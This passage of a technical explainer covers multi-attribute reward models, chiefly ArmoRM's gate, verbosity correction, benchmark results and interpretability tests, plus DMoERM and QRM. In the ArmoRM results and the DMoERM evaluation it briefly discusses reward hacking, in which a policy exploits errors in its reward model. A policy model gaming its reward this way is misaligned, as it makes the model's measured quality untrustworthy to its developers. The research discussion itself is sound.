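The symbol $\phi$ stands for the gate's parameters. Because the backbone processes text from left to right, its output at the end of the prompt can't depend on the answer that follows. The model already computes that output to score the answer, so the gate adds almost no computation. If the prompt is part of a longer conversation, the gate's input also reflects the earlier turns.

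The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, followed by a softmax. It has roughly 6.3 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the heads. Anyone can read the weights it produces, but the calculation that produces them is as opaque as in any other neural network.

Leaving verbosity aside for now, the final score is the weighted sum of the attribute scores. Suppose there are only two attributes, helpfulness and safety. Answer A is helpful but risky, and answer B is more cautious:

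| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Total with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 | 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82 |

A wins under the first set of weights, which might suit a question about algebra, and B wins under the second, which might suit a question about mixing cleaning chemicals. The attribute scores are the same in both cases. A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.6 on safety, so it wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is above two thirds.

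Two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights, which has a useful mathematical consequence. If $w_i$ is the set of weights in head $i$, the total is

$$\sum_i g_i\, w_i^\top f_\theta(x \oplus y) = \Big(\sum_i g_i\, w_i\Big)^{\!\top} f_\theta(x \oplus y)$$

The expression in brackets is another list of 4,096 numbers. So for any one prompt, ArmoRM works exactly like a single-score reward model with one linear head, which the gate produces by blending the 19 heads. The blend changes from prompt to prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the insides of reward models, advises against treating the gate as one fixed direction.

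### Training the gate on comparisons

The second stage freezes the heads as well as the backbone and trains only the gate. Nobody has data on the right weights for a prompt, so the gate learns from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss with an extra scale factor $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\beta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}}-R_{\text{rejected}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is an answer's final score. The only change from the usual loss is that $\beta$ multiplies the score difference. Training adjusts $\phi$ and $\beta$ together to minimize the loss.

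ArmoRM needs the scale factor $\beta$ because its scores lie close together. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to one, so two answers may differ by only 0.05. Without $\beta$, the model would predict a 51% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, even if almost everyone prefers it. With $\beta = 100$, its value at the start of training, the predicted chance is 99.3%. Any positive $\beta$ leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

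To see how the gate learns, take answers A and B again and suppose it starts with equal weights of 0.5. B leads by 0.15 overall, because it trails by 0.3 on helpfulness and leads by 0.6 on safety. If a rater chose B, training should widen B's lead. Write $z_i$ for the raw value the gate gives attribute $i$ before the softmax, $\Delta r_i$ for B's lead on that attribute and $\Delta R$ for B's overall lead. Then

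$$\frac{\partial\,\Delta R}{\partial z_i} = g_i\,(\Delta r_i - \Delta R)$$

For safety this is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.225, and for helpfulness it is 0.5 × (−0.3 − 0.15) = −0.225. Training therefore shifts weight from helpfulness to safety for this prompt and others like it. In general, an attribute gains weight when it favours the chosen answer more strongly than the current total does.

The gate thus learns to reproduce raters' choices, without any explicit rule that safety should count more for risky prompts. A large weight means that an attribute's score helped predict which answer raters chose for similar prompts. As with Nvidia's fixed weights, the division of weight between two attributes that nearly always agree, such as helpfulness and correctness, is weak evidence of which one people care about.

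The comparisons come from ten datasets with about a million pairs in total. The largest are UltraFeedback (340,000 pairs), Prometheus 2 (200,000) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (157,000). Others cover code, mathematics and safety. For HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the researchers used versions in which ratings had been converted into pairs, so they trained the gate on the same simplified data they had criticised as a basis for reward models. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, about ten passes through the data, and took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

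### Removing the preference for verbosity

Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity. Since the gate can't give any attribute a negative weight, the total would rise with verbosity too. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each score before weighting it, by subtracting a multiple of HelpSteer's verbosity score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that, across a reference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity:

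$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

The reference dataset is UltraFeedback, and the measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two scores rank the answers and ignores the size of the gaps. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if the scores show no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

Four invented answers show how the correction works:

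| Answer | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Rank on helpfulness (4 is best) | Corrected helpfulness, λ = 0.4 | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.46 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.28 | 2 |

The correction lowers the rank correlation between verbosity and helpfulness from 0.6 to 0. Answer 3 still ranks first, but the shortest answer now ranks above the longest.

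The final score combines the corrected scores with the gate's weights:

$$R = g_\phi(f_\theta(x))^\top r' = \sum_i g_i\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Verbosity now appears in two places. It has its own weight from the gate, and it appears in every correction. Its overall coefficient is

$$c_{\text{verbose}} = g_{\text{verbose}} - \sum_i g_i \lambda_i$$

The coefficient on verbosity is negative whenever the corrections add up to more than the gate's weight on verbosity, even though the gate's weights are never negative. Suppose the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.3 to correctness and 0.1 to verbosity, and the corresponding values of $\lambda$ are 0.4, 0.3 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its $\lambda$ gives corrections of 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the coefficient is 0.10 − 0.43 = −0.33.

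With those numbers and no correction, a long answer that scores 0.80 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.90 for verbosity beats a short one that scores 0.75, 0.80 and 0.30, by 0.81 to 0.72. The correction reverses the result, and the short answer wins by 0.59 to 0.42.

The rule gives verbosity itself a $\lambda$ of 1, because any other value would leave a multiple of the verbosity score, which is perfectly correlated with itself. If the released model follows the rule strictly, the verbosity attribute's own term cancels out, and the verbosity score's coefficient can be positive only if some other attribute has a negative $\lambda$. When a prompt asks for a long essay, the gate can reduce the length penalty by favouring attributes with small corrections, but it has little scope to reward length itself.

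The correction also works only on average, because each $\lambda_i$ is the same for all prompts. A score could still be higher for long answers to history questions if it is lower for long answers to other questions. A policy in training may also write answers unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation need not be zero for those answers. Like other penalties on length, the correction can lower scores for useful detail as well as for padding.

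### Reading the score of one answer

A user of the released model can see all 19 attribute scores, the gate's weights and the coefficients after the verbosity correction. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in the model card, the documentation published with the model, using an example from HelpSteer's validation set. The prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the answer is a plain list of nine words, one of them repeated.

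Their code first converts five of the predicted scores back to HelpSteer's scale, so that a user can compare them with the human ratings:

| Attribute | Predicted | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.78 | 3 |
| Correctness | 2.86 | 3 |
| Coherence | 3.48 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1.38 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1.30 | 2 |

The predictions are all somewhat low, by 0.14 points for correctness and 0.70 for verbosity, but they put the attributes in roughly the right order. A single example can't show how accurate the heads are in general.

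Next, the code prints the three largest coefficients by absolute value: 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The verbosity coefficient is negative because of the correction. This answer's verbosity score is 0.359 on the model's own scale, so verbosity contributes −0.109 × 0.359 = −0.039 to the final score. Adding up these products for all 19 attributes gives the final score, and the code checks that the two match.

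The same arithmetic explains why one answer beat another. Both answers have the same coefficients $c_i$, so the difference between their scores splits exactly into one part for each attribute:

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_{i=1}^{19} c_i\,\big(r_{i,A} - r_{i,B}\big)$$

A user can also change a coefficient, such as by setting the verbosity coefficient to zero, and recalculate the ranking without retraining. No single-score model allows either of these things.

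But the largest coefficient in the example is hard to explain. Code complexity has more than twice the weight of instruction-following, although the question is about vocabulary and neither it nor the answer contains any code. Perhaps the code-complexity head responds to some broader feature of answers that happens to predict people's choices for such prompts. It learned only from answers to programming questions, so its name may not describe what it measures in a list of synonyms. The sum shows exactly how much each head contributed, but a user needs other evidence to know what each head was responding to.

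### Results on RewardBench in 2024

Wang, Xiong and colleagues announced ArmoRM in a blog post in May 2024, when it ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. By the time their paper came out in June, Nvidia's 340B model had edged ahead:

| Section | HelpSteer2 (Nemotron-4 340B) | ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | HelpSteer2 (Llama 3 70B) | Preference model that reads both answers together (Llama 3 8B) | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Bradley-Terry model used as ArmoRM's backbone (Llama 3 8B) |
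|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 89.3 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 87.1 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 91.5 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Older data (half weight) | 67.4 | 74.3 | 66.5 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

ArmoRM's total score came within 0.3 points of that of an Nvidia model more than 40 times its size. The gap was this small because ArmoRM did much better on the older data, which has noisy labels. On the four main sections alone, Nvidia's model averaged 92.0 and ArmoRM 90.8. Nvidia's model led by more than ten points on Chat Hard, while ArmoRM led by nearly four on Reasoning.

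ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher overall than its own backbone. Almost all of the gain came from Chat Hard and Reasoning, with a smaller gain on Safety and a slight drop on Chat. But the backbone was not trained on all of the ratings and comparisons used for ArmoRM, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difference is due to the design and how much to the extra data.

### How much the gate contributed

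The June preprint has no experiment that separates them. The version published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, adds one. Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with 19 learned weights that stay the same for every prompt, and kept the heads, the verbosity correction and the rest of the training set-up unchanged:

| Version | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older data |
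|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's own single score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 heads with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 heads with the gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

With fixed weights, the 19 heads improve on the backbone by 1.3 points. Letting the weights vary with the prompt adds another 4.1 points, about three quarters of the total gain. The gate raises Chat Hard by 14.5 points and Reasoning by 4.8. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that prompt-dependent weights help most in complex cases.

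The experiment gives good evidence that the gate helps, but weaker evidence about why. The fixed-weight version has 19 numbers to adjust and the gate has 6.3 million, so the gate can learn far more from the same million comparisons. Some of what it learns may be specific to the benchmark, since many of the training pairs came from GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 also labelled part of Chat Hard.

The experiment also does not show that the accuracy depends on having named attributes. To test that, researchers could train a single-score model with a similarly large output network on the same comparisons, or put the same gate on 19 heads not fitted to ratings. The paper reports neither test. If either model also reached 89, the names would still be useful for inspection but would not explain the high score.

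All of the paper's results come from RewardBench. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with ArmoRM, so they did not test whether it reduces reward hacking, one of their reasons for building it. They also did not test whether people can use the attribute scores to find faults. They warn that malicious users could study an interpretable reward model to find its weaknesses.

ArmoRM's score did not stay near the top for long. In January 2025, RLHFlow reported 95.4% on RewardBench for a later design that has a larger backbone and combines attribute scores with a decision tree. In June 2025, the list of top models in *RewardBench 2*, a harder test, did not include ArmoRM. Another 8B model led the list with 84.1. Researchers still use ArmoRM. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests five reward models, of which only ArmoRM predicts separate attribute scores.

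## What tests of ArmoRM found inside it

ArmoRM's score breakdown doesn't show what each head was responding to, or why code complexity counted most for a question about synonyms. To find out, researchers can trace how the model computes a score or compare each head's scores with people's ratings of the quality the head is named after.

Mohammed Suhail B. Nadaf took the first approach in *reward-lens* (April 2026), which compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of about the same size. Each model scored about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

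### The layer where a preference forms

Both models process a text in 32 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other words in the text, and a small neural network called an MLP. Each component adds its output to a running list of 4,096 numbers, and the head computes a score from the list after the last layer. Because the head only computes a weighted sum, Nadaf could also apply it to the list after any earlier layer to get a provisional score.

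For each pair, Nadaf tracked the gap between the two answers' provisional scores. The preference counts as formed at the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. The table gives that layer as a fraction of the model's depth, so 0.90 means about layer 29 of 32. The figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs.

| Pairs testing | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
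|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Skywork's preferences form late for all four kinds of pair. ArmoRM's preferences form earlier and vary much more from pair to pair. Nadaf interprets this as a sign of ArmoRM's many heads and its gate.

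That explanation is hard to reconcile with ArmoRM's frozen backbone, whose layers work exactly as they did in the single-score model FsfairX. The difference from Skywork must come either from the two backbones' different training or from the head weights that Nadaf used to read ArmoRM's layers. Running the same analysis on FsfairX would help show which.

By default, the library ignores ArmoRM's gate and averages the 19 heads, giving each a weight of 1/19. In the synonyms example, the gate gave code complexity nearly four times that weight. The default analysis therefore examines a score that ArmoRM never outputs. Nadaf describes the average as an approximation, and the library can also return each head's weights separately.

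Some of ArmoRM's early preferences may also be noise. Preferences with smaller final gaps seem to form earlier, with correctness first, followed by verbosity, helpfulness and safety. A chance fluctuation in an early layer can more easily reach half of a small gap than half of a large one.

### Contributions and effects

Because every component adds to the same list, the final score splits almost entirely into contributions from the 64 components. Nadaf found the ten largest contributors for each kind of pair, then measured the overlap between two of these top-ten lists as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share six components contain 14 different ones, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

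ArmoRM's overlaps ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, so any two lists shared six to eight components. Skywork's ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, or nine to ten shared components. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM relies on different components for different qualities, while Skywork uses nearly the same ones for all. But "safety" and "helpfulness" here are kinds of test pair, and Nadaf used the same average of the 19 heads for all of them, so the result doesn't show that ArmoRM's safety head draws on different components from its helpfulness head.

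A component can also contribute a lot to a score without the preference depending on it. Nadaf tested for dependence by replacing one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and measuring how much the score changed. Repeating this for all 64 components gives a second ranking. The table shows the rank correlation between the two.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
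|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On average, a component's contribution in ArmoRM barely predicts the effect of swapping it. In Skywork, components with larger contributions tended to have smaller effects. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP contributed the most, 5.60 points, but swapping it barely changed the score. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for a missing late one, whereas every later layer builds on the early ones.

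These correlations rest on very little data, since Nadaf tested only one pair for each quality. The swap may also be too crude. A change of 30.31 points is almost five times the average gap between the two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Replacing one answer's information with the other's should roughly close the gap, so a change this large suggests the swap put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. The two answers often differ in length, and the software matches them position by position, so it may swap information about unrelated words.

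The breakdown of a total into 19 attribute scores is exact despite this mismatch. But it remains unclear why an answer gets a high score for, say, honesty, and component contributions seem to be a poor guide.

### Small tests for bias

The library also tests for biases, using pairs of answers that differ in one respect. ArmoRM scored answers higher when they sounded confident or used headings and bullet points, while Skywork scored them lower. Both gave much lower scores to flattering agreement with a false claim. ArmoRM barely responded to length, which is the aim of its verbosity correction. But the tests used only three pairs for length and two for each of the other biases, and Nadaf recommends at least 30. With two pairs, the measured effect can look very large just because the two results happen to be similar.

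Nadaf then looked for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, in the models' internal numbers, and measured how closely each concept's direction matched the head weights, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The closest match was 0.34 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM, so none of these concepts comes close to explaining ArmoRM's averaged head. Pushing the internal numbers towards a concept also moved ArmoRM's score only about 1% as far as Skywork's, but the gaps between ArmoRM's scores are also only about 1% as large, so little follows from this difference.

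### Whether the heads fit their names

None of these tests checks whether the honesty head measures honesty. ArmoRM's paper doesn't either, since it reports accuracy only for the combined score. No scholarly study seems to have tested all 19 heads. The main evidence that each head measures the attribute it is named after is that it was trained on ratings labelled with that attribute.

A fair test of whether a head measures the quality it is named after needs pairs of answers that differ in that quality and are about equal in the rest. Ordinary comparisons are a poor test because if a rater chooses the safer of two answers and the helpfulness head scores the other one higher, the head may well be right. The test should also check whether the matching head does better than the other 18. If the safety head predicted helpfulness ratings just as well as the helpfulness head, a developer would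 learn little from the heads' names.

The human ratings in HelpSteer2 would allow such a test for five heads. The verbosity head should be the easiest to test, because verbosity ratings are almost unrelated to helpfulness ratings. The helpfulness and correctness heads would be much harder to separate, because their ratings are nearly interchangeable.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on how much ArmoRM's accuracy depends on its way of combining the scores. Its model was trained on the same 569,000 rated examples and uses the same frozen backbone, but replaces the linear heads and the gate with a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into 19 attribute scores. Different starting numbers can lead to different scores, so repeated runs can show that people might reasonably disagree about an answer.

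The researchers averaged over all runs and all 19 attributes to get a single score. They report that the model matched or beat ArmoRM across five newer benchmarks. A plain average that counts verbosity as much as correctness can apparently do as well as ArmoRM's learned weights if a stronger network supplies the attribute scores. The five benchmarks did not include the original RewardBench, where ArmoRM's gate had helped.

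### ArmoRM on later benchmarks

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared ArmoRM on seven benchmarks with other reward models, including a new series of their own single-score models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | ArmoRM (8B) | Skywork-V2 (0.6B) | Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The better of two answers | 90.4 | 85.2 | 96.4 | 86.7 |
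| RewardBench 2 | Mostly the one correct answer among four | 66.5 | 61.3 | 84.1 | 64.9 |
| PPE Preference | Choices made by chatbot users | 60.6 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 67.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that can be checked | 60.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 67.1 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 64.6 | 74.5 | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors, despite differences in style | 69.2 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult questions | 59.7 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 59.8 |
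| Average | | 67.4 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 70.4 |

ArmoRM scored well on RewardBench, but a model with less than a tenth of its parameters beats it on every benchmark except the two versions of RewardBench. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem across 31 open reward models, where a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring gains elsewhere.

ArmoRM is particularly weak at judging programming. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports how often ArmoRM scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The rate was 68% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but only 54% on the programming problems of MBPP Plus, where guessing would give 50%. None of ArmoRM's five heads for code is designed to score whether a program works.

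On RM-Bench, ArmoRM seems no better than its backbone, FsfairX, at spotting errors, but style sways it much less. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives FsfairX 86.5% on easy pairs, 71.3% on normal ones and 43.3% on hard ones. Liu and colleagues give ArmoRM 80.4%, 71.5% and 55.8%, so the two models are level when the styles match. A correction for verbosity should have this effect, but its exact size is uncertain, because the two papers' figures for another model differ by almost seven points on hard pairs.

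### Which reward models lead in 2026

Skywork-V2 leads mainly because of its data. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and trained on 26 million comparisons, which people and language models had selected from 40 million. In a preliminary run, a model trained on about 290,000 of these comparisons, far fewer than the roughly one million used for ArmoRM's gate alone, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

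Named qualities were still used, but in the labelling. For each pair of answers, a language model wrote notes on what a good answer to that prompt should offer and how to judge it. In a small experiment, labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw the notes, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well.

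By mid-2026, a judge that works through written criteria had caught up with Skywork-V2. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model follows a set procedure of choosing the criteria that apply, running tools such as a code checker, recording evidence for each criterion and then giving its verdict. It averaged 86.2 on the paper's benchmarks, against 85.6 for Skywork-V2, while other judges that write out their reasoning scored lower. A person can check the recorded evidence, which a single score doesn't allow, but each judgement takes many steps.

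Written criteria don't guarantee accuracy, especially in small models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 48 to 54 on RewardBench 2 when they used such criteria, below ArmoRM's 66.5. One 4-billion-parameter judge scored higher without the criteria (56.5) than with them (51.3).

A high rank is also a better guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers than to how well it trains a policy. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated with benchmark scores at 0.87. In PPO training, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark raised the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, provided that they shared the policy's model lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Another reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised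 the policy only to 54.5. It was built on Meta's own chat version of Llama, while the policy came from a different lab's version. ArmoRM's score of 66.5 therefore tells a developer little about how well it would train a particular policy.

### ArmoRM as a ready-made score

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (October 2026) compares ArmoRM and two other reward models with human ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

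*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses ArmoRM to guide software that removes private details from text. A language model rewrites one detail at a time, either deleting it or making it vaguer. ArmoRM scores each version, and the search spends more effort on the kinds of rewrite that score well, stopping when a version passes a set threshold. The researchers also tried a classifier trained to detect whether private facts can still be inferred, both alone and combined with ArmoRM. The search uses ArmoRM's final score but not its 19 attribute scores, none of which is about privacy.

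## DMoERM, QRM and PrefMoE: other ways to build the experts

ArmoRM's experts are linear heads, but three other designs use more elaborate ones. In DMoERM (March 2024), each expert is a fine-tuned version of a whole language model. In QRM (September 2024), each expert predicts a range of likely ratings. In PrefMoE (May 2026), the experts score how simulated robots move, and nobody decides in advance what each expert should measure.

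### DMoERM: a model for each task and an expert for each quality

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) was motivated by two problems. The first is that training a reward model on one kind of task can make it worse at another. A model trained only on roleplay picked the answer people preferred in 56.7% of roleplay pairs, but adding data from chitchat and text creation lowered this to 52.0%. The second is that annotators disagree. In a small trial, they agreed on the overall verdict about five percentage points more often when they first judged five separate qualities.

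DMoERM therefore has two layers. In the outer layer, a small router sorts each input into one of five tasks, and only that task's reward model scores the answer. The inner layer has one expert for each quality that matters to the task. Quan calls these qualities capability points:

| Task | Capability points |
|---|---|
| Text creation | Fit to the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, logic |
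| Roleplay | Personality and emotional investment, conversational sense, empathy, relationship traits, personal style, richness of content |
| Objective knowledge | Correctness, objectivity, reasoning, logic, depth of knowledge, relevance to the question |
| Subjective knowledge | Persuasiveness, logic, range of viewpoints, breadth of knowledge, relevance to the question |
| Chitchat | Conversational sense, proactivity, emotional expression, empathy, richness of content |

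Correctness appears only under objective knowledge, so a false claim in a persuasive essay lowers no score with that name.

Quan trained each task's model in three rounds. In the first, he trained a complete reward model on 60% of the task's human comparisons. In the second, he created the experts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, here of rank 32. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, LoRA trains 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

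The labels for the second round came from Baidu's Ernie Bot, which compared two answers on one capability point at a time. Quan asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and dropped the pair if the verdict changed. The third round used the remaining 40% of the human comparisons to train a small network that merges the experts.

### Merging the experts before they give a score

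In the second round, expert $i$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, and an output layer turns that list into a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_i = (W + \Delta W_i)\,x, \qquad r_i = \sigma(w_i^\top z_i + b_i)$$

Here $W$ stands for the task model's weights and $\Delta W_i$ for the expert's correction. Before the third round, Quan removes the output layers. The merging network receives the lists themselves, joined end to end:

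$$r = \sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{PReLU}(W_0\,[z_1;\dots;z_k] + B_0) + B_1\big)$$

PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and rescales negative ones. Quan merges the lists because the capability points may be related in ways their final scores no longer show.

This makes the reward much harder to read, because two answers could get the same score on every capability point and still get very different rewards. Suppose the empathy expert's list has only two numbers, and its output layer uses only the first. The lists (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9) then give the same empathy score, but the merging network can use the second number to rank one answer far above the other.

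Quan suggests putting the removed output layers back when someone wants to see how an answer scored on each point. That would help a developer find a weak expert, but it wouldn't show how much empathy counted towards the reward, because DMoERM has no weight on the empathy score.

### How well DMoERM works

Quan's dataset has 21,680 conversations, over 98% of them in Chinese, and people ranked several answers to each. Two annotators judged every item and settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, they agreed 74% of the time, so a reward model is unlikely to score much higher.

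Most of the baselines are ensembles, which combine five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. One takes the average of the five scores and another takes the lowest. A third subtracts a penalty from the average when the five scores differ. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model agreed with people, for three sizes of the Qwen language model:

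| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Best ensemble | 62.6 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| DMoERM's inner layer only, with five general capability points | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Full DMoERM | 70.7 | 72.1 | 73.2 |

GPT-4 scored 62.3 when the prompt included one worked example. The smallest DMoERM beat the largest single model by ten points, so design mattered far more here than model size.

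Some of the gain probably comes from Ernie Bot's judgements, which the baselines were not trained on. When Quan trained the inner layer on a random sixth of the data, so that it used about as many labels as the baselines, DMoERM's lead over the best ensemble at 1.8B fell from 4.4 points to 1.5. This test controls for the number of labels but not their source, and Ernie Bot's labels may help a small model more than extra human rankings would. Quan also did not try the merging network on an ordinary ensemble, which would show whether the experts need to specialise in named qualities.

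The experts learned their assigned labels. On roleplay, they matched Ernie Bot's labels on new pairs 80% to 86% of the time. But Quan had removed the pairs that Ernie Bot labelled inconsistently, and did not compare the experts' judgements of qualities such as empathy with people's.

Quan also tested whether DMoERM resists reward hacking, but only on roleplay and with only the inner layer. A larger reward model, fine-tuned on the same task data, scored the resulting answers. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents another mixture-of-experts reward model meant to reduce reward hacking, calls this a common check. If the score used in training keeps rising while the larger model's score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in its reward.

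In best-of-n sampling, Quan drew up to 60,000 answers to each prompt. Beyond about 8,000, the larger model's scores for the answers picked by the ensembles began to fall, while its scores for DMoERM's picks held steady. DMoERM also did better in 3,000 steps of PPO when Quan compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting point.

The larger model may make some of the same errors as the reward models it evaluated, since it was trained on the same data, so human judgements are better evidence here. At the last checkpoint, annotators preferred DMoERM's answers to those of the ensembles about 87% of the time for best-of-n sampling and 68% for PPO.

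One prompt asked for a brief description of the smell of dim sum drifting out of a box. The policy trained with a single reward model wrote a long passage comparing the smell to a shy maiden, while the policy trained with DMoERM wrote two sentences. This is only one example, but many reward models give higher scores to this kind of excess.

All this takes a lot of computing and money for a small model. Training the inner layer for one task took about 80 hours of computing on an A100 graphics card, eight times as much as training a single reward model of the same size. The Ernie Bot labels cost about $3,000.

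### QRM: predicting a range of ratings

QRM stands for Quantile Reward Model. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) kept most of ArmoRM's design, including the frozen backbone, the 19 attributes, the verbosity correction and a gate that takes only the prompt as input, but changed the heads. If half of all users would rate an answer 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a head trained on squared error predicts 0.5, which no user would give. Dorka wanted the model to show this disagreement.

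QRM does this with quantiles. The 0.1 quantile of a set of ratings is the value with 10% of the ratings below it, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. To predict the quantile at level $\tau$, quantile regression uses a lopsided loss. For a rating $y$ and a prediction $\hat q$, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(y,\hat q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\hat q) & \text{if } y \ge \hat q \\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat q-y) & \text{if } y < \hat q \end{cases}$$

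At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is a low one.

Suppose five answers look the same to the model, and their ratings are 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The total loss for three possible predictions is:

| Prediction | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
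| 0.2 | **0.22** | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | **0.45** | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.65 | **0.13** |

For example, predicting 0.7 at $\tau = 0.1$ is too high for the ratings 0.2 and 0.6, which adds 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54 to the loss, and too low for 0.8 and 0.9, which adds 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.03. The best predictions at the three levels are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, which together describe the spread of the ratings.

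Dorka fitted 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 0.05 to 0.95, so QRM has 361 linear heads where ArmoRM has 19.

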